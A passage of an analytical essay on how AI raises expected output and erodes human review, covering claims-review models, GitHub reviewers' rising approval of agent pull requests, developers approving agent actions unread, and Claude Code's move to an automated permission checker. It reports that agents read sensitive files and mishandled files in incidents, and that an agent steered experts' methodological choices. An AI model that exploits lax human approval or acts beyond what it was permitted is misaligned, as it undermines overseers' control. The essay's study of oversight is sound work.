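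However, the rule would cost more than the night off did. The consultants who took a night off managed without extra staff, probably because they could avoid some of their late work or share it better. The insurance company would still receive 200 files a day for each of its present reviewers, so it would need nearly 60% more reviewers to keep up. The closer precedent is therefore the first trial, in which the firm provided a fifth consultant. Boston Consulting Group also saw more satisfied staff and better teamwork within months. An insurer would see the cost of slower review at once, but might not learn for years, if ever, that it had wrongly refused a claim.

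## How AI raises expected output and shortens the time for review

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* still provides the best evidence that AI can raise a workplace's expectations without an order from management. The paper covers a US technology company that left the use of AI up to its staff. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed the office two days a week, followed the firm's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations.

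Work there intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that had belonged to others: product managers and designers wrote code, and staff absorbed work that might once have justified hiring someone. They also worked during what used to be breaks, even while waiting for a file to load. And they worked on more tasks at once, for example writing code themselves while AI produced another version, or running several AI agents in parallel.

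Ranganathan and Ye connect the rise in expectations to this multitasking, which became a visible and ordinary way to work. Many employees felt more pressure than before they had AI. In an interview with Laura Counts of the same university, Ye described how "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance", which is close to a definition of the expectation ratchet. Ye was most surprised that people spoke of momentum while prompting, yet some felt stretched and less able to disconnect when they looked back over their work. BlackBerry users had likewise felt in control of each message but under pressure overall. In a blog post about the study, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), the programmer Willison describes working on two or three projects in parallel and feeling almost drained after an hour or two.

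### From workload to deference

Ranganathan and Ye measured workload, not deference to AI, and do not report how long employees looked at each AI output. They warn that overwork can impair judgement, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also had no similar firm without AI for comparison. A small technology company probably employs more people who enjoy new tools than an insurer does.

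The firm's engineers spent more total time on review, but they may have spent less on each item. For example, an engineer who used to review five pull requests in 100 minutes and now reviews twelve in 180 minutes gives each one 15 minutes instead of 20. The article doesn't report whether the time for each item fell, so the extra review time doesn't rule out a loss of discretion.

Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, describes an "AI efficiency trap" in which a heavier workload might lead employees to defer to AI. In Walther's account, employees first try AI on particular tasks and keep control of the decisions. Managers notice the faster output and raise the workload, while AI becomes a routine part of the job. To keep up, employees hand over harder tasks, including analysis they used to do themselves. Eventually the higher output becomes the standard, and they no longer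 feel able to do the job without AI. The claims reviewer might begin by asking for summaries of long files, receive more files because she finishes early, and end up letting the AI weigh the medical evidence.

This is a conceptual proposal. Walther calls the cycle predictable but presents no original data showing that workplaces go through it in this order. The order matters because if people hand over the analysis before anyone raises their caseload, convenience is enough to explain their deference, and the ratchet isn't needed to explain it. In Walther's account, managers also raise expectations deliberately, whereas Ranganathan and Ye saw expectations rise largely without explicit demands.

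### How common the pressure is

Public employees seem to have felt little of this pressure in the early years of AI chatbots. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 of them in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* About 80% of those who had used generative AI thought it made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. The 29% average hides wide variation, from more than half of users in South Africa to fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the US.

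Most of these people had started using AI on their own. In the EU, 65% used generative AI, while only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. This may explain why expectations stayed low, since a manager who doesn't know her staff use AI has no reason to expect more of them. Users reported higher expectations most often where organisations had adopted AI most widely, in South Africa and in technology departments. But Esnaashari and colleagues used an unweighted online sample whose South African members were younger than the rest, so the comparison between countries is rough.

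Later polls give higher figures. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) cites a finding by Owl Labs, which makes videoconferencing equipment, that 57% of UK workers face higher output expectations because of AI. In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 US computer-based workers, 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned that poll. Expectations may well have risen since early 2025, but the polls differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't show by how much.

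In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), one software developer reports that bosses who now assume faster work are "giving me more work to do in less time". Another found that reviewing AI code with subtle mistakes took longer than writing the feature from scratch. A developer in both situations would have less time for review even though the review takes longer. Others in the same study said AI made their work easier. Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) questioned 44 software practitioners for *The Illusion of Relief* and also found effort moving towards checking and correcting AI output, but could not determine whether the total workload had gone up or down. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) links AI adoption to burnout among developers through organisational pressure and heavier workloads, and finds that autonomy weakens the effect.

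### Demands that employers make openly

Many employers have already made AI use a formal expectation. In 2025, Shopify's chief executive told staff that using AI was now a "baseline expectation" and would count in performance reviews, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* (2025) reports similar expectations at Box and Duolingo. Meta told employees that it would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the policy as fully active by February 2026. That month, Accenture began tracking how often its senior staff logged in to AI tools and told them that using the tools would be a factor in promotion decisions (Jordamøn,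 2026).

An output target is more likely to shorten review than a requirement to use AI, because checking takes time away from producing. An employee who is only required to use AI can still check everything it produces. Engineers at Amazon said that using AI was technically optional but that they needed it to meet output goals, which affected their performance reviews. According to a New York Times report reproduced in Picciano (2025), the company had also raised those goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. According to Futurism, one engineer's team had shrunk to about half its size but still had to produce the same amount of code, which would roughly double each person's share. These reports rely on the accounts of three engineers, so they can't establish how common such targets are, even at Amazon.

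The cybersecurity company Mimecast ties bonuses partly to company-level targets that do not require employees to use AI. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) quotes vice president Tim Seamans, who calls these targets "almost unachievable" unless employees rethink their work around AI. Employees can decline to use AI in roughly the sense that the claims reviewer can reject its recommendations. AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use, so managers can easily spot anyone who holds back.

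Meta has changed its performance reviews to reward output over effort, according to Fortune (2026). If an insurer did the same, a file that a reviewer approved after two minutes would count as much as one she approved after twenty, unless someone also measured quality. Some employers' requirements reach employees as unspoken norms. *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’* (Dobson, 2026) cites a report that half of the companies that added AI requirements to non-technical roles never formally told their employees. Those employees would have had to pick up the new standard from colleagues, much as lawyers with BlackBerrys did.

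### A target that came down

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed data to study an explicit demand that employees use AI. A large medical-device company in China gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant, but fewer than 15% tried it in the first month. The company then required each of the 5,000 to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

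Employees did little more than the rule required. Among those who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Nearly a third of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work, and activity surged as the monthly deadline approached.

After three months, branches complained that the requirement took too much time, and headquarters halved it. Where the lower target took effect, each employee submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the drop. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. Gong and colleagues could separate the effect of the change from other trends because branches adopted it at different times. Headquarters had announced it in a memo instead of a formal notice, and 15 branches were still enforcing the old target in December. The case shows that a workplace demand can come down within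 months when people complain to someone with the power to change it, but that the old target can easily stay in force where nobody has clearly withdrawn it.

Pressure to use AI has eased elsewhere too. HRD's *AI tokens are exposing what companies got wrong about adoption* reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI tools by April, and that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it. Managers have a reason to limit heavy AI use because it costs the company money. They have less reason to slow down a claims reviewer who approves files faster, since she saves the company money, at least until the mistakes surface.

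Workers can also keep using an AI tool after they are no longer required to. CUHK Business School describes research at a Chinese online education company where sales staff temporarily had to use an AI tool that recommended teachers for trial classes. To the researchers' surprise, the staff kept using it afterwards. This is evidence of a lasting habit but not necessarily of deference to the AI, because the staff may have found its recommendations good.

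### Where the saved time goes

If employees keep the time that AI saves them for themselves, employers see no extra output that would lead them to expect more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found signs of this in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Recent users of generative AI reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure during working hours. Workers who feared higher targets would behave this way, though the survey does not establish their motive. Suh and Oh expect that turning saved time into output will require a change in incentives. Performance reviews that reward output are one such change.

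Danish data also show little change in hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on the use of AI chatbots to administrative records and ruled out an effect on recorded hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Recorded hours would reflect a much longer official working week, but not a prompt sent over lunch. According to a summary of the paper, 85% of users spent the time they saved on other job tasks, while far fewer did more of the task that had become quicker. This fits poorly with the ratchet, which depends on people doing more of the same task. However, a claims reviewer has few other tasks, so she would probably use the time saved on one file to review the next.

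*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from US time diaries. After ChatGPT appeared, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer than people in less exposed ones. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. The study measures exposure by how closely an occupation's tasks match AI patents, so it doesn't show whether the people who filled in the diaries used AI, and its data end in 2023. The increase was largest where workers had little bargaining power or firms faced strong competition, which might explain part of the contrast with Denmark.

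Jiang and colleagues also examined the move to remote work in 2020. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring. AI may therefore also raise expectations by making each person's output easier for managers to see.

AI can make individual tasks easier but still increase a worker's total workload if managers respond by assigning more tasks. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that developers who used either code suggestions or a chatbot reported a lower workload than those without AI, though using both together felt like more work than using suggestions alone. The researchers chose the tasks, so the study could not test whether managers would assign more work when developers finished faster.

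### A reviewer's day in numbers

None of these studies measured how long people look at each AI recommendation. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what would follow if a rising caseload shortened review.

Suppose the claims reviewer has *H* = 420 minutes a day for files, after breaks and meetings, and divides them equally among *N* files. The AI's recommendation is wrong in a share *e* = 2% of files. Her chance of missing an error is exp(−*H*/(10*N*)), which means that every ten minutes of reading cuts it to about 37% of what it was. The number of errors she misses in an average day is then

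$$M = N e \exp\left(-\frac{H}{10N}\right)$$

| Files a day | Minutes per file | Chance of missing an error | Errors missed per day | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 7 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 81% | 3.2 | 0.76 |

She misses about one error a month when she reviews 20 files a day, and more than three a day when she reviews 200. That is about 66 times as many, because the files contain ten times as many errors and she is between six and seven times as likely to miss each one.

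She also catches more errors, because more of them reach her. A manager who tracks only the errors that reviewers catch would see that number more than double and could conclude that review had improved.

### How the norm climbs and what could hold it back

To turn this into a ratchet, suppose each reviewer aims 10% above the office's norm in order to look a little better than average. The office then builds half of the excess into the next quarter's norm. If *n*ₜ is the norm in quarter *t*, then

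$$n_{t+1} = n_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.1n_t - n_t) = 1.05\,n_t$$

The norm grows by 5% a quarter, so it triples in about five and a half years. No single increase looks alarming. When the norm rises from 60 files to 63, for example, reviewers have 20 seconds less for each file, and each reviewer misses about one more error a month.

At this rate, the norm would take almost twelve years to rise from 20 files to 200. Reaching 200 within two years would require something stronger, such as an order from management or a tool that lets reviewers far exceed the norm. For example, if reviewers could finish twice the norm every quarter, and the office still added half of the excess to the norm, the norm would rise tenfold in under six quarters.

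A fixed minimum time per file would stop expected output from climbing. If every file had to get at least ten minutes, a reviewer could finish at most 42 files a day and would miss about 0.3 errors in them. But an office can measure how long a file stays open on a screen more easily than how long someone reads it. The employees who repeated queries to raise their counts would probably have found a way to inflate their reading times too.

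Errors that people notice could also limit the norm's growth. Suppose the office lowers the norm by 5% for each missed error per reviewer per day that it discovers. If it promptly discovers every missed error, the norm levels off at about 83 files, where each reviewer misses one error a day and the reduction cancels the growth. If it discovers only one in five, the norm keeps rising to about 290 files, and by then each reviewer misses five errors a day. An insurer will learn that it wrongly refused a claim if the customer appeals, but few people complain when it wrongly pays one.

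Better AI would not slow the rise in the norm, but it could keep the harm from growing. The AI's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.03% for the reviewer to miss no more errors at 200 files a day than at 20. If the norm rose by 5% a quarter, the error rate would need to fall by about 14% a quarter at first and by about 6% towards the end. AI could plausibly improve that fast, and if it improved faster, customers would suffer fewer mistakes even though reviewers read less. The reviewer's discretion would still shrink. At an error rate of 0.03%, she would come across an error only about once in 17 working days, which would give her little reason to keep looking.

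### Doubtful assumptions

The 10% rule is probably the weakest part of the model. At the medical-device company, only one user in twenty went more than 10% over the target. Those employees gained nothing from extra queries, but a reviewer may impress her manager by closing extra files, so she has more reason to exceed the norm. Still, the model's results depend heavily on the 10% figure. If reviewers aim only 2% above the norm, the norm grows by 1% a quarter and takes more than 27 years to triple. Korean workers who take their saved time as leisure might not raise the norm at all.

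Another assumption in the model is that every extra file takes time away from checking. In practice, a reviewer spends part of her day looking up policies and writing letters. If this paperwork took 11 of her 21 minutes per file and the AI took over all of it, she could handle 42 files a day and still spend ten minutes checking each one, as before. Part of the rise in output could therefore happen without shortening review. Working longer hours would help much less, because giving 60 files 21 minutes each would take 21 hours.

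The formula for missed errors treats all errors alike. Some are obvious within seconds, such as a payment with an extra zero. A reviewer will miss others however long she reads, because finding them would take a phone call to a hospital. If most errors are one of these two kinds, a faster pace adds fewer missed errors than the formula implies.

A sensible reviewer would also spend more time on some files than on others. Suppose the AI could mark 20 of the 200 files as doubtful, and 80% of its errors were in those 20. If she spent the whole day on them and approved the other 180 unread, she would miss about 1.2 errors a day instead of 3.2. Her decisions would be better overall, but she would be deferring to the AI on nine files out of ten.

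## How approving AI agents' code and actions became routine

Programmers who review AI-written code leave a much better record than claims reviewers do. On GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, anyone can see who reviewed a pull request in a public project, when, and whether they approved it, asked for changes or only left comments. Researchers can therefore follow the same people as they review one AI contribution after another.

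*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025. The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. The share ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer inline comments, which are remarks attached to a particular line of code.

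Most of the late reviews still did not end in approval. By subtraction, about 52% consisted of comments alone. Some of those comments probably told the agent what to do next. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people who review AI pull requests often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently, and that many AI pull requests get no review at all. A study of reviews can't count those. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the 400 reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

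### The comparison with human-written code

To check whether these reviewers had become less strict in general, Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human contributions and 30.7% of the AI ones. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of AI code was about ten percentage points higher. The gap was wider in July, but that month's figure for human-written code rests on only 207 reviews.

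General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation. But Yu and colleagues compared whole groups of reviews, because too few people had reviewed enough AI-written and human-written code in both periods to measure how individual reviewers changed. The human-written code may also have changed. If developers began giving their easier jobs to agents, the pull requests they still wrote themselves would have been harder on average, and reviewers would have had good reason to approve fewer. The AI pull requests stayed about the same size over the period, though a short change can be harder to judge than a long one.

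### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers had learned to trust the agents, had too much to review, or had become habituated.

The makers of the agents updated them during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more code because the code was better. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality, which is the most serious gap in the study. A simple model makes clear how much depends on it. Suppose reviewers approve every good pull request and approve a bad one with probability *m*. If *q* is the share of pull requests that are good, the approval rate is

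$$A = q + (1-q)\,m$$

If *m*, the share of bad pull requests that reviewers approve, starts at 5%, an approval rate of 27.9% means that about 24% of pull requests were good. The rate could then rise to 42.4% either because the share of good ones rose to 39% while reviewers stayed as strict, or because the code stayed the same and reviewers became five times as likely to approve a bad one. About 7% of approved pull requests would be bad in the first case and about 43% in the second. Researchers could find out which is closer to the truth by counting how many approved changes someone later had to repair or undo.

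The study contains some evidence that better code does not fully explain the rise in approvals. If the agents had improved, approvals should have risen with the date. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date once they took that number into account. However, half of the reviewers did 17 reviews or fewer, and for each of them experience and date increased together, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Reviewers may also have learned from experience that an agent was better than they had first assumed, which would be a good reason to trust it more even if the code had stayed the same.

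The evidence that workload caused the approvals is mixed. The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have had more other work to do, although the wait doesn't measure how long they spent reading. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites separate research that associates AI contributions with greater review pressure in open-source projects. But if backlogs were causing the approvals, longer waits should have gone with more of them, and Yu and colleagues found almost no such relationship.

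Yu and colleagues favour habituation over trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because of how reviewers' comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before. The researchers reason that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

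Comments are a poor measure of inspection, which weakens the argument. Reviewers mostly comment when they object to something, so one who reads a pull request for half an hour and finds no fault may leave the same record as one who approves it without opening the file. Better code would therefore also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the possibility that reviewers' trust was justified.

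*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations from other projects, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This suggests that they were not approving by reflex, since people who do so would not usually ask for another round. However, the average could mask a decline over time, with reviewers going through many rounds in their first month and few in their sixth.

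### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An agent also does things that never appear in its pull request. To fix a login problem, for example, it might open a file of passwords, install a program from the internet or delete old records. A developer could check every line of the finished code without learning that any of this had happened. The developer's chance to object comes earlier, when a permission prompt for a single command interrupts their work.

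In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they reviewed their agents' code and approved their agents' actions. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. A manager therefore can't assume that an engineer who reviews code carefully also reads permission prompts.

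The 61% figure counts anyone who was often careless about at least one of seven types of action, so it is higher than the figures for particular actions. Among all respondents, 36% often let agents use the internet or connected services without looking closely, and 21% did the same when agents asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. Some quick approvals are also reasonable, since a developer who has seen an agent run the same harmless test forty times has little to gain from studying the next request.

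Ignorance of the risks does not seem to explain why developers approve agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after accounting for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone were also less careful than others about six of the seven types of action. But people who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were more careful about several of the most sensitive actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a person something concrete to check.

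Half of the developers in the survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, which is consistent with an expectation ratchet. But the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect), and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Anxiety might also explain the correlation, by making developers both feel more pressure and admit more readily to cutting corners.

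Wu and colleagues recruited mostly through social media and a paid survey site, so their sample was not representative. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that looked careless, duplicated or fraudulent. Respondents described their own habits, and people may be reluctant to admit approving things unread, so the true figures could be higher.

### How Claude Code changed its default

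At the start of 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch the prompts off, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this unsafe in most situations.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Users with around ten sessions did so in about 5% of turns, compared with 9% for more experienced users, according to the study as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn lasts from the user's instruction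 until the agent stops to wait for the next one.

Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* accepts that interpretation and suggests that users get better at judging when to intervene. The interpretation is plausible, but users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Part of the rise in interruptions may just replace those refusals. The rise is also modest, and someone watching the agent can stop an action only if it takes long enough for them to notice it.

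In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the refusal rate fell by more than half in less than five months. But the mix of users and commands may have changed, so the comparison is uncertain.

A high approval rate, like a low number of overrides, proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users do have an incentive to stop reading carefully. If one command in a thousand were dangerous and reading a prompt properly took 20 seconds, a user would spend more than five and a half hours reading harmless commands for each dangerous one.

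Users had also found ways to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version, in which people type instructions as text, had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were extremely broad. A rule that allows any Python code, for instance, lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write a Python program to do it. A quarter of interactive sessions began with nearly all prompts switched off.

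Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its plans for individuals and small teams, starting August 14, 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). In this mode, an automatic check reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks those it classes as risky. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. By early December, the latest version of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

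Manual approval remains available, and Anthropic's documentation still recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users therefore have nearly the same formal authority over the agent as they did in January. But manual approval is no longer the default, so a user who wants to approve each action now has to opt in.

Other companies have made similar changes. Gomes and McPeak announced an automatic reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, arguing that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the agents often offer such a reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. Developers who want to answer only the important questions can't easily find a product that works that way.

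Users drifted away from approving each action before anyone told them to stop, much as professionals drifted into answering mobile email at night. The shift differed from email in that Anthropic explicitly chose the new default, and management at the health company Garner Health applied auto mode to all 550 employees.

### The experiment with paid testers

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the researchers wanted to measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

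Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. It designed the study, sells the product, and published the figures in the announcement in which it asked customers to accept the new default. The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted every file. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a research company would not let them do real damage. An engineer with access to her employer's customer database would probably look harder, so 13.6% is likely too low for work with serious consequences. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends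 to make people more careful, and probably few of them felt the pressure of a real deadline.

These objections apply less to the decline from 17% to 5%, because the setting was just as artificial at the start of a session as at the end. The decline would be less convincing if the dangerous prompt did not appear at random moments. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so they could make up more of the late group, and they might have been careless from the start.

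If the decline is real, it is a fairly clear case of habituation, but habituation within the session can explain only part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. In many real cases, the prompt is also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that did not tell users enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The command in Anthropic's experiment was plainly dangerous, however, so most of the testers who approved it probably had not read it properly.

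Research from outside the company supports the general picture, though not the exact numbers. In 80 of the 290 incident reports, users had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. The study also tested a design in which "Always Allow" covered only a limited area, such as one folder. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this design as with ordinary prompts. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that how much access people grant depends partly on the options the prompt offers.

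### Plans and finished work

The same users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, usually in ordinary language, and the user sees it before the work begins. Given how often they reject plans, users do not seem to have become indifferent to everything the agent proposes.

One reason for the difference is that a developer who wants a new payment page knows whether a plan describes the page she has in mind, but may not know whether a particular command is safe. She also sees far fewer plans than commands, so she has less chance to get into the habit of approving them. And someone who asks to see a plan has already decided to check it. The 39% includes plans that people rejected because they changed their mind or thought of something to add, so it does not measure how many mistakes they caught.

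Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. An AI system classified the decisions in each session and credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read at a normal speed.

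People also check the finished work. Engineers at the software company Adobe and at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, let agents work in auto mode, overnight in Nuro's case, and review the resulting pull requests. Engineers have therefore partly shifted their scrutiny from individual actions to the plan and the final pull request. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, but it makes the final review more important, and Yu and colleagues found approvals rising at that stage.

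Another experiment gives reason to doubt that people keep control of the larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (the study of what causes what) a dataset and an AI agent, and asked each for a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this. They chose the method their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

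Both methods were defensible, so none of these choices was a mistake. The agent argued honestly for its preference, and a specialist who weighed the argument and found it convincing was not deferring. But a coin flip determined most of the analysis, and more than half the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A developer could likewise reject two plans in five, feel in charge, and still let the agent decide most of the questions that have no obviously wrong answer.

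### Ratchet or habituation

Habituation explains much of this evidence, even if colleagues' expectations did not change. Anthropic's testers had no manager counting their output or colleagues to keep up with, yet their refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%. Some of the GitHub reviewers presumably work on public projects in their own time.

There are also indirect signs of an expectation ratchet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission decisions, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than what people want. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the agents that employees worked with interactively logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their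 agents produced. Employees in that position have to leave most of this output unread, whatever their habits.

Auto mode could also ratchet up expectations. Anthropic says that customers' employees who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. Part of the difference may be because productive engineers adopt new tools first. But colleagues and managers can easily see how many pull requests someone completes, so the higher number could become the norm, as in the caseload model. An engineer who approves each action herself could then look slow.

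A third reason some changes persist is that software stores users' decisions. A user who is tired one afternoon may tell Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and that rule can stay in force long after she has forgotten it. The share of users with their own allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It would tend to grow even if habits stayed the same, because some users write their first rule each month and few have a reason to delete one. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns of a related problem with tools that predict future permissions from past ones. If a user approves actions because she is tired, such a tool could treat those approvals as her preference and ask even less.

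Observing a new team member would help to show whether engineers approve AI agents' work quickly out of habit or because their team expects it. Suppose an engineer who has never used an AI agent joins a team that approves nearly everything within seconds. If habit is the cause, she should read her first approval prompts slowly and speed up over weeks, as she would if she worked alone. If the team's expectations are the cause, she should speed up as soon as she notices how much her colleagues finish.

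The change of default offers a much larger test, because auto mode removes most of the prompts that cause habituation. Users should pay more attention to the few questions they still get. But if they are under pressure to produce more, they will probably spend the time they save on additional tasks and read the remaining questions no more carefully than before. The rejection rate for plans could offer a similar test. If it fell well below 39% as people ran more agents at once, and the plans were no better, habituation to command prompts could not explain the fall.

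A company could settle the question more directly with an experiment. It could show a randomly chosen half of its teams how many pull requests each colleague completes, and hide the totals from the other half. Every team would review the same number of AI pull requests, a few of which would contain a harmless mistake planted by the company. If both groups missed more of the mistakes as the months passed, habituation or growing trust would be enough to explain it. If the teams that could see the totals missed more than the others, expectations would be part of the cause. The company could then hide the totals from everyone and see whether the teams that had seen them started reading more carefully again.

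## Why overriding an AI recommendation costs more than accepting it

A reviewer who reads a file closely may still approve a recommendation she doubts, because rejecting it could bring her more trouble. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim, and after reading the file she puts the chance that the AI is wrong at *p*. Accepting a wrong recommendation brings her blame *A*, and rejecting a right one brings her blame *R*. An override also takes effort *c*, since she has to write out her reasons and perhaps defend them to a supervisor. On average, accepting costs her *pA* and overriding costs (1 − *p*)*R* + *c*. She does better by overriding when

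$$p > \frac{R+c}{A+R}$$

If *A* and *R* are both 10 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 0.55, so she overrides once the AI seems slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose accepting has become normal in her office. Managers forgive a wrong acceptance because anyone would have done the same, so *A* falls to 4. A mistaken override looks like her own lapse of judgement, so *R* rises to 16 and the threshold to 0.85. If she thinks the AI is 80% likely to be wrong about a file, she would have overridden it before but now accepts it, although the customer deserves the money in four out of five such cases.

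Because the AI is usually right, she needs strong evidence to reach either threshold. Suppose it errs in 2% of files, as in the earlier caseload model. To be 55% sure of a mistake, she needs to find a detail in the file that is about 60 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. To be 85% sure, she needs a detail nearly 280 times as likely, and she will seldom find one in two minutes.

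*A* also depends on how likely someone is to discover the mistake. If only one in twenty wrongly refused customers appeals, a blame of 10 becomes an expected blame of 0.5, which is less than the effort of an override. Whenever *A* is smaller than *c*, the threshold exceeds 1, and a reviewer who cares only about blame and effort will accept a recommendation she knows is wrong.

### How acceptance makes itself safer

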